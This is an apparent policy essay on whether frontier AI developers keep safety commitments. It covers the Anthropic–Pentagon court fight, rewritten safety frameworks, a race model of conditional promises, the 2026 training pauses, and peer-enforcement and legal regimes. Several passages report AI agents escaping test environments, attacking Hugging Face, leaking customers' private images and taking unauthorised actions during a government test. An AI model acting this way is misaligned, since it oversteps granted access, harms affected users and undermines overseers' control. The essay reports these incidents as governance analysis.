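Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she called the question of who should decide what AI is safe to do an important public debate. Her final ruling, on August 27, mostly favored Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had done so without first giving it a hearing. She set aside the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

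The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on the 2018 law on September 25. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function. The majority held that Anthropic's way of shaping Claude was manipulation in this sense, even if its motives were noble. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the 2010 law's narrower definition.

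Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception and subversion, but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Hers is the more natural reading, because sabotage involves concealment and Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract that the Pentagon accepted.

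The courts also disagree about the government's motive, and the wording of the laws can't explain that. Lin relied on posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation. Both courts could be partly right. The refusal may explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance agency did.

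For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the wider bans have no legal force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, a fairly small sample.

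### How Anthropic compares with Yahoo, Google and Apple

Anthropic's case fits the older pattern quite well. The company refused alone, and almost everything it had was within the government's reach, but the dispute was public, its staff didn't face immediate arrest, and it could go to court. The nearest precedent is Apple's fight with the FBI. Anthropic had more to lose, because the FBI never tried to stop other companies from doing business with Apple.

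This is some of the best evidence that a frontier developer will keep a promise when doing so hurts its business. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would also hold back a dangerous model while a rival moved ahead. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so giving in publicly would also have damaged its standing, particularly with its own employees. And it had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions before it refused to drop the last two.

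The dispute may also make developers less likely to refuse the government in the future. Losing in 2008 seems to have discouraged Yahoo from fighting in 2015. A developer that reads the D.C. Circuit's opinion will likewise expect to lose if the Pentagon makes the same threat. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

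If a developer quietly gives in to a government demand, the public may never know. Ross notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on government demands, but that transparency reports don't currently seem to cover attempts to change a model's training data or its guardrails (the restrictions on what it will do). The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic became public because both sides talked to the press. Developers could add a line for such demands to their reports, with little effort or risk unless they had something embarrassing to disclose.

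### The state as threat and enforcer

In digital rights the state is usually the threat. A GNI member can check and try to narrow almost any demand for user data, and will rarely do harm by being too cautious. AI safety is different because the state may also be the only body strong enough to make a developer keep its promise. If a company is about to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, we should want an official to demand that it stop and the company to obey.

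So a frontier developer that promises to resist governments has to distinguish demands that add a safeguard from demands that remove one, and the same officials may make both. Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic signed the 2026 White House accord with the president who had called it a "radical left, woke company". The accord commits the company to controls on its models, though the government had punished it seven months earlier for keeping two restrictions on them.

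The appeals court's reasoning could bring the two roles into conflict. A safety framework may require a developer to withdraw a model that proves dangerous, or to train the next version to refuse more requests. If the Pentagon relies on that model, either step could "deny" a function it wants. Since the majority held that motive doesn't matter, the Pentagon might be able to treat a developer's safety promise itself as a supply chain risk. The court didn't decide such a case, and officials may never bring one, but a company's lawyers will notice the possibility when they next revise its framework.

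An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to be lenient about its dangers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for the government's voluntary review. According to news reports that Lin cited, the agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by the spring. A civilian regulator that doesn't use the models for intelligence or war would have a weaker conflict of interest, although it would still answer to the same president.

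## When keeping the promise costs a market or a lead

A company can face commercial pressure to break a promise without any order or threat. If it keeps the promise, it earns less or falls behind a rival, but nobody goes to prison in either case. The company can also rewrite the promise before it starts to hurt its business, an option Yahoo's staff in Beijing didn't have.

### Google and Apple in China

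Google opened its censored search engine for mainland China, google.cn, in January 2006. It argued that Chinese users were better off with a censored Google than with none. It told users when it had removed search results, and it kept Gmail out of the country so that the police couldn't demand people's emails from local staff. Google went on censoring for 17 months after it helped found the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose principles don't require a company to leave a country with bad laws.

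In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and targeted the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and that it was no longer willing to censor google.cn. That March it began sending the site's visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Analysts put its Chinese revenue at about $300 million to $600 million a year, or 1% to 3% of the nearly $24 billion it earned worldwide in 2009. The lost future sales were probably worth more, because China already had 384 million internet users and the number was growing fast.

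Google made a real sacrifice by withdrawing from China, but its GNI membership probably had little to do with the decision, since the hack gave it a separate reason to leave. After Google stopped taking part in censorship, the average search in China was probably more censored than before. Google's share of Chinese search revenue fell from about 36% to about 20% within a year, and most of the difference went to Baidu, a local company that censored more thoroughly.

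By 2018 China had about 800 million internet users. That August the news site The Intercept revealed that Google had spent more than a year building a censored search app for China, codenamed Dragonfly. A prototype blocked searches for phrases such as "human rights" and linked each search to the user's phone number. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and US politicians from both parties objected. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. By then Google had no search business in China, so it was giving up only a potential market, and Beijing might never have let the app launch. Still, a founding member of GNI had been building a product that would have been very hard to reconcile with GNI's principles, and it stopped only after somebody leaked the plan.

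Apple had much more at stake. The region it calls Greater China brought in $44.8 billion in its 2017 financial year, about a fifth of its revenue, and Chinese factories assembled most of its iPhones. In 2017 Apple removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store at the government's request, as it later told two US senators. A VPN (virtual private network) can route a connection through another country, which lets people in China read blocked websites. In February 2018 Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud data, along with the encryption keys, to China, where a state-owned company operates the service. Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against the law requiring this, and that closing iCloud in China would have been worse for its customers.

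Google gave up a market worth 1% to 3% of its revenue, and Apple complied to keep one worth about 20%. This fits the idea that companies keep their principles only until doing so costs them too much revenue, but two companies can't establish that. Apple had also promised less. It wasn't a GNI member, and it published no human rights policy until 2020. In that policy, Apple promises to respect national law where it conflicts with human rights standards, so both of its decisions in China would have been consistent with it.

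### How AI developers rewrote their promises

Between February 2025 and February 2026, three leading AI developers replaced promises that might have cost them contracts or time.

| Company | Earlier promise | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | February 2025: human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |
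| OpenAI | 2023: no release of a model whose risk stays above "medium" after safeguards, with no exception for what rivals do | April 2025: OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | 2023: a pause in development if it can't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reach the next danger level | February 2026: a company plan that it expects to carry out regardless of rivals, and stricter steps that it won't commit to alone |

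Google made its promise in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It let the Maven contract lapse, and that October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It added that it lacked some required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway. Even so, the promise seems to have cost Google some business for a few years.

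When Google removed the promise, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. Five months later, the Pentagon gave Google an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same size as Anthropic's. Google's new wording refers to international law, which permits many weapons, so it is close to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" standard, which Anthropic later refused to accept.

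In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised that before relaxing anything under its new clause, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Critics objected to the clause at once (Fortune, 2025), but these conditions make it considerably narrower than they tend to suggest.

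The reasoning behind the clause makes the most sense for misuse. If a rival has already released a model that will explain how to build a weapon, a criminal will use that model, and OpenAI's stricter safeguards protect hardly anyone. The reasoning works badly for accidents, because each developer adds its own risk whatever the other does. If each of two developers has a 5% chance of losing control of an agent in a given year, and the chances are independent, the risk that at least one does is nearly 10%.

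Anthropic's change went furthest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic could always revise this requirement. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee points out that the company had long warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself more tightly.

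Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

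Since the change, Anthropic has promised less for itself than it recommends to the industry. If a model could help an expert team create a novel biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that thieves couldn't use stolen model weights to cause a catastrophe. It says this would probably take security at roughly level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, a level meant to stop most routine attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic itself promises only that its protections for such a model will be at least as strong as those it already had for less dangerous models, though it may well do more.

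Google's withdrawal from China partly supports Anthropic's argument, because Baidu took the business and censored more. But Google's departure could not have made Baidu behave better, whereas Anthropic's first framework seems to have influenced its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation. A promise that one company makes alone can therefore be worth more than the risk it directly removes. Anthropic lists setting an example among its aims, but a company that announces it won't go first sets a weaker one.

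Anthropic also wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before keeping it required a large sacrifice. Dropping the promise was more honest than leaving it in place and ignoring it, and Anthropic replaced it with some that are easier to check, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But now nobody will ever learn whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise. By July, Anthropic had revised the document four more times, and it still included the appendix on competitors.

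### The Future of Life Institute's index

The broadest review of these changes is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in every area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

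The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is too strong for OpenAI's clause, which allows adjustments only if they don't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

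The institute does both research and campaigning. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company endorsed the 2025 statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Some of the reviewers also campaign on AI risk. Two indicators out of 37 can't explain why most companies did so badly, but they are a reason not to make much of small differences between grades.

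Readers can check the finding about the four companies without relying on the grades, by comparing the old and new documents. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents support it, although "weakened" fits OpenAI better than "abandoned" because OpenAI still promised to halt development of a model that reached the company's highest danger level. The index doesn't cover what happened when OpenAI thought a model might have reached that level, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

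### When a clause about rivals supports restraint

A conditional promise can sometimes do more for safety than an unconditional one, although the institute's reviewers see clauses that depend on competitors' actions as weakening a commitment. Two imaginary developers, Cedar and Hazel, have each built a dangerous model. Each can release it now or hold it back until it is safe. The table gives their monthly profits in arbitrary units, with Cedar's first.

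| | Hazel holds back | Hazel releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Cedar releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cedar earns more by releasing, whatever Hazel does: 5 instead of 3 if Hazel holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if Hazel releases too. The same is true for Hazel, so both release and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had held back.

If Cedar promises to hold back no matter what, Cedar is worse off and the public is no better off. Hazel can release knowing that Cedar won't follow, and Hazel earns 5 a month while Cedar earns nothing.

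Now suppose Cedar promises to hold back for as long as Hazel does. If Hazel holds back for a year, it earns 36. If it releases at once, it earns 5 a month until Cedar notices and follows, and 1 a month after that. If Cedar notices after one month, Hazel earns only 16 over the year, so it does better by holding back. Releasing at once earns more only if Cedar takes more than six months to notice. Unlike the unconditional promise, then, the conditional one protects the public if Cedar detects a release quickly.

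The threat weakens near the end of a race. If the race will end in three months and Cedar needs two of them to notice a release, Hazel earns 11 by releasing and 9 by holding back. Many people in AI expect that the first company with a system that can do its own research will gain a lasting lead, so the temptation to release may be strongest when the models are most dangerous.

A conditional promise also gets weaker as the number of rivals grows. If each rival has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, a company with one rival has a 10% chance of being freed from its promise, and a company with four has a 34% chance. The least careful developer then sets the standard for the others. OpenAI's condition that it will stay more protective than the rival helps only a little, because a company can meet it by being slightly more protective than a rival with very poor safeguards.

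It also matters who decides that the condition has been met. Cedar gains if it can wrongly announce that Hazel has released something dangerous, whether it is lying or sincerely believes it on thin evidence. OpenAI's clause is fairly good here because the trigger is a release, which everyone can see, and OpenAI must announce the change. Outsiders could then test the rival's model and tell OpenAI if it was wrong.

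Anthropic's new arrangement is harder to check. Under its previous framework, Anthropic had to maintain the safeguards unless a rival had moved ahead without them. Under the new one, it will follow its own advice to the industry where it can "be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same. The difference matters when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI is protecting its weights properly, it would still have to maintain the safeguards under the old wording, but under the new wording it could reasonably say that it isn't confident. Such uncertainty is normal because developers can't see each other's internal security or training runs. For the new clause to support restraint, developers would need to be able to inspect one another or have an outsider do it.

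Developers' calls for a general slowdown have the same weakness. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support one. As the Future of Life Institute notes, each wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none offered to move first. If Cedar and Hazel each promise to stop once the other has stopped, each can keep its promise without ever stopping.

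### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A few weeks later OpenAI did stop some of its work on its own. News reports linked this to its safety framework, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards (quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

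OpenAI's own posts confirm that it paused a large training run, but they describe a different order of events from the simple account, in which a "Critical" rating came first and the pause followed.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical for cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls |
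| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Launched the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI paused a large reinforcement learning run for about a month. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for doing well. The run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing the first one. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it restarted the run once it had put new safety and security requirements in place. The restart came four days before OpenAI announced the Critical rating.

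It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise or was never quite required to act on it. On a literal reading, the promise applied only once OpenAI decided that a model was Critical, and by the time it announced that decision it considered the safeguards ready. On a more generous reading, OpenAI acted on a suspicion when it could have waited for proof. OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it reached its conclusion about Astra the night before publication, which is much faster than a company would move if it were trying to avoid its promise.

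But OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, which is a sensible way to find out whether safeguards work, though it isn't quite what "halt further development" means. It may also have needed to stop sooner. In July, experts asked whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had already reached the Critical level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The agents did something similar, although people could argue about how new the attack was and how well defended the target was. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

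The pause was costly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and puts the extra computing needed for monitoring at about 20% of the computing monitored. OpenAI also had a strong reason not to slow down, because it was behind at the time. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and describes shareholders as disappointed.

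Liu also reports that some online commenters suspect a safety pause could be a cover story for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. The Hugging Face attack makes OpenAI's account more believable, because it happened in public and plainly called for some response. The agents' escape had also made OpenAI's systems look unsafe to its customers, so the company would have had to spend part of what it spent on security anyway.

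The pause was short, though. OpenAI launched Astra less than four weeks after first saying the model might be Critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In late September another agent got out of its test environment, and OpenAI paused training again, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. So OpenAI has shown it will accept delays of a few weeks when something has visibly gone wrong, but keeping its promise hasn't required it to give up the lead for a year.

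The promise may not last. On the day OpenAI announced the two-week pause, it also said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the new version should cover training as well as release and suit more capable models, which could make it stricter. Readers can check by comparing the sentence about halting development in the two versions.

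### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic also paused, although it no longer had a promise to do so. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it disclosed in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic had also been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all, which was another sacrifice because product engineers build what a company sells.

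On November 30 Anthropic announced a further delay of six weeks for its next model, to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson describes a delay to the model's release, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to its training. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can keep training and lose much less ground to its rivals.

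These pauses make it harder to credit OpenAI's framework for OpenAI's own pause. OpenAI had promised in writing to halt development at a certain point, and Anthropic had withdrawn such a promise, yet both stopped some training for a few weeks after alarming incidents in the same month. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the wording of the commitments. It is only one pair of companies, however, and OpenAI's framework may still have determined some details, such as which work on Astra had to stop. Anthropic may also have been trying to win back people it had upset by changing its policy. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) places the November delay in the context of mounting criticism from the AI safety community.

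Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of that delay. Investors may have thought the next model was very powerful, or that the company was less likely to have a disaster, though a single day's trading is weak evidence for either. But if investors reward short delays, companies will find it easier to make them, and a six-week delay is little evidence of how a company would behave if investors opposed the delay.

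Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, told Nolan in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than the case-by-case decisions it has had so far. Cedar and Hazel need the same thing. Hazel can rely on Cedar's restraint only if it knows in advance when Cedar will stop and can check that it has, and it can do neither if Cedar announces a pause only after it is over.

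### Who gets hurt

AI developers do have one reason to keep their promises that Yahoo and Apple mostly lacked, which is that a safety failure can harm the developer directly. When Yahoo gave the police Shi Tao's emails, he went to prison and Yahoo's business carried on. The company suffered far less than he did, and only because people found out. When OpenAI's agents escaped, OpenAI had to stop training, rebuild its systems and explain itself to its customers, some of whose private images the agents had leaked.

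This changes the payoffs for Cedar and Hazel. Suppose a developer that releases a dangerous model also expects to lose an average of 2.5 units a month from accidents with it. Cedar would then earn 2.5 by releasing alone, less than the 3 it earns if both hold back. If Hazel releases, Cedar loses 1.5 by following and nothing by holding back. Cedar therefore does better by holding back whatever Hazel does, and needs no promise of any kind to do so. The same is true whenever the expected loss is more than 2 units a month and the company knows it.

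Developers may not know how great the risk of a serious accident is. They have little experience of such accidents, and a company that badly wants to release a model is likely to underestimate the risk. The companies that paused in 2026 did so after incidents that made the danger obvious and did limited damage.

A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If releasing early would earn it an extra $20 billion, the developer can expect to profit from the risk even though the expected damage is five times its extra earnings.

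Developers have even less reason to guard against misuse. If a stranger uses a model to make a biological weapon, the developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, but most of the people killed will have no connection to the company. The developer's position would be much closer to Yahoo's in 2004 than to OpenAI's in July 2026.

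## Peer enforcement and law behind voluntary promises

A developer whose mistakes mainly harm other people has little financial reason to keep a safety promise. American nuclear operators had a similar problem and dealt with it by inspecting one another, under a regulator that could close any of their plants. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, where, according to the paper, industry consortia were key to improving safety. These industries are the best evidence that voluntary schemes can work, but how well their lessons apply to AI depends on whether it has the conditions that made those schemes work.

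### How nuclear operators grade one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. Some of the inspectors work for INPO and others come from other companies' plants, so they know where to look for the usual problems. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance crews and interview staff, and they compare what they see with standards deliberately set above the legal minimum. The team reports its findings to the company's chief executive. The company responds with a plan, and the next team checks whether it did what it planned.

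INPO also gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. The public never sees the grades, but at an annual meeting the chief executives learn how everyone else's plants did. In his 1994 history *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees treats embarrassment in front of peers as one of INPO's main sources of power.

INPO can also put financial pressure on operators. Their mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require a plant to carry about $1 billion of property insurance, so an operator that INPO expelled might be unable to run its reactors. A company that GNI expelled would lose its seat at GNI's meetings.

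Operators also share liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a serious accident at any plant can cost every operator up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. The incentive is weaker than that maximum suggests. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected cost is $158,000 per reactor per year, roughly what a large reactor earns from four hours of electricity sales. Operators have more to fear from a public reaction that closes everyone's plants, as happened in Japan after the Fukushima accident. If a reactor is worth $3 billion to its owner, the same annual chance of losing it has an expected cost of $3 million a year, about 19 times as much.

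The regulator matters too. INPO correctly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company acted on the criticism only after the regulator intervened. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and by early 1988 the company's two top executives were leaving.

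INPO's overall record looks good. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. INPO can't take all the credit, because the regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities make more money when their reactors keep running. Peer inspectors also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

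### What aviation keeps confidential

Since 1976, aviation's best-known voluntary scheme has let American pilots report their own errors to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent in well over a million reports.

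This supports GNI's argument that people are more candid when they don't expect punishment. But NASA publishes the reports in a database that anyone can search, without identifying the pilots, while GNI mostly names the company and withholds the details of the case. AI developers would find it hard to copy NASA exactly, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which company had lost control of an agent.

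### Which conditions AI lacks

| Condition | US nuclear operators | GNI members | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes | Rarely | To some extent |
| Insurers act on peer grades | Yes | No | No |
| A regulator can stop the work | Yes | Not over GNI's promises | In the EU, but not generally in the US |
| Members seldom compete | Mostly true when INPO began | No | No |
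| Inspectors know what good practice looks like | Mostly | Partly | Not yet |

Digital rights lacked nearly all of this. When Yahoo handed over Shi Tao's account information, Google didn't lose its licence or pay his family. Frontier developers are somewhat closer to the nuclear operators, since an accident at one brings demands to regulate or slow down all of them. But they compete much harder than the utilities of 1979, which mostly had local monopolies and could share what they knew without losing customers. Making a model safer also often delays its release, whereas safer reactors tend to run for more days a year.

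Insurance could help enforce safety promises even if private insurers can't fully cover an AI catastrophe. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five developers, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. Private insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s either, which is why Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose five developers each agreed to pay up to $10 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them. If each had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, each would expect to lose about $400 million a year from its four rivals' mistakes, and would therefore have a good reason to send inspectors to their offices.

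### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules for brokerages under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

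Developers would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wanted it running within months, ideally before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). Coordinating a slowdown would be the most valuable part of the plan, because developers currently have no way to check whether others are holding back.

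A voluntary body would lack much of what makes FINRA work, though. The law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Federal supervision has also been necessary. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police the dealers on its own stock market, and made it reform. An AI body that developers could leave, and that no agency supervised, would be more like GNI than FINRA.

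The idea moved quickly at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report that within three days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). INPO would be much weaker if a large operator had stayed out, since an accident at that operator's plant could still have shut down everyone else's plants.

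Two weeks later the companies signed the 2026 White House accord, under which each finds its own auditor. The industry-funded body was still a proposal in early November, when GNI compared the developers' policies.

### What the new laws require

California, New York and the European Union have meanwhile turned parts of the voluntary commitments into law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
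|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Developer must publish one and comply with it | Much the same | Act requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks; companies that sign the code must write a framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
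| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff who report to officials or managers | No section of its own | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act since August 2026 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly in size. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or about $1 million every 20 minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3% of its annual turnover would be about $800 million, which is large enough to matter to a company. But the European Commission has had the power to fine AI developers for only four months, and New York's law is not yet in force.

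California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, and OpenAI denies the Midas Project's accusation that it broke the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has some stronger provisions. It bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Outside evaluators rarely get to examine this internal use.

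But the state keeps these summaries confidential, along with incident reports. From 2027 the public will get an annual digest with the companies' names removed. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A Pentagon contract might therefore override a state safety duty, and the Pentagon is the customer that has pushed hardest for fewer restrictions.

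The whistleblower section covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it protects what they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators. It would therefore do little for the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, even if their account of the dismissals is right. EU law also protects people who disclose information publicly in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

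### Why the Hugging Face breach went unreported

The Hugging Face breach was the first big test of SB 53's incident reporting, and the law didn't apply. At an August 10 hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require a death, an injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk materialises when more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion. Nobody was hurt when the agents broke into Hugging Face, and there is no evidence of damage on that scale.

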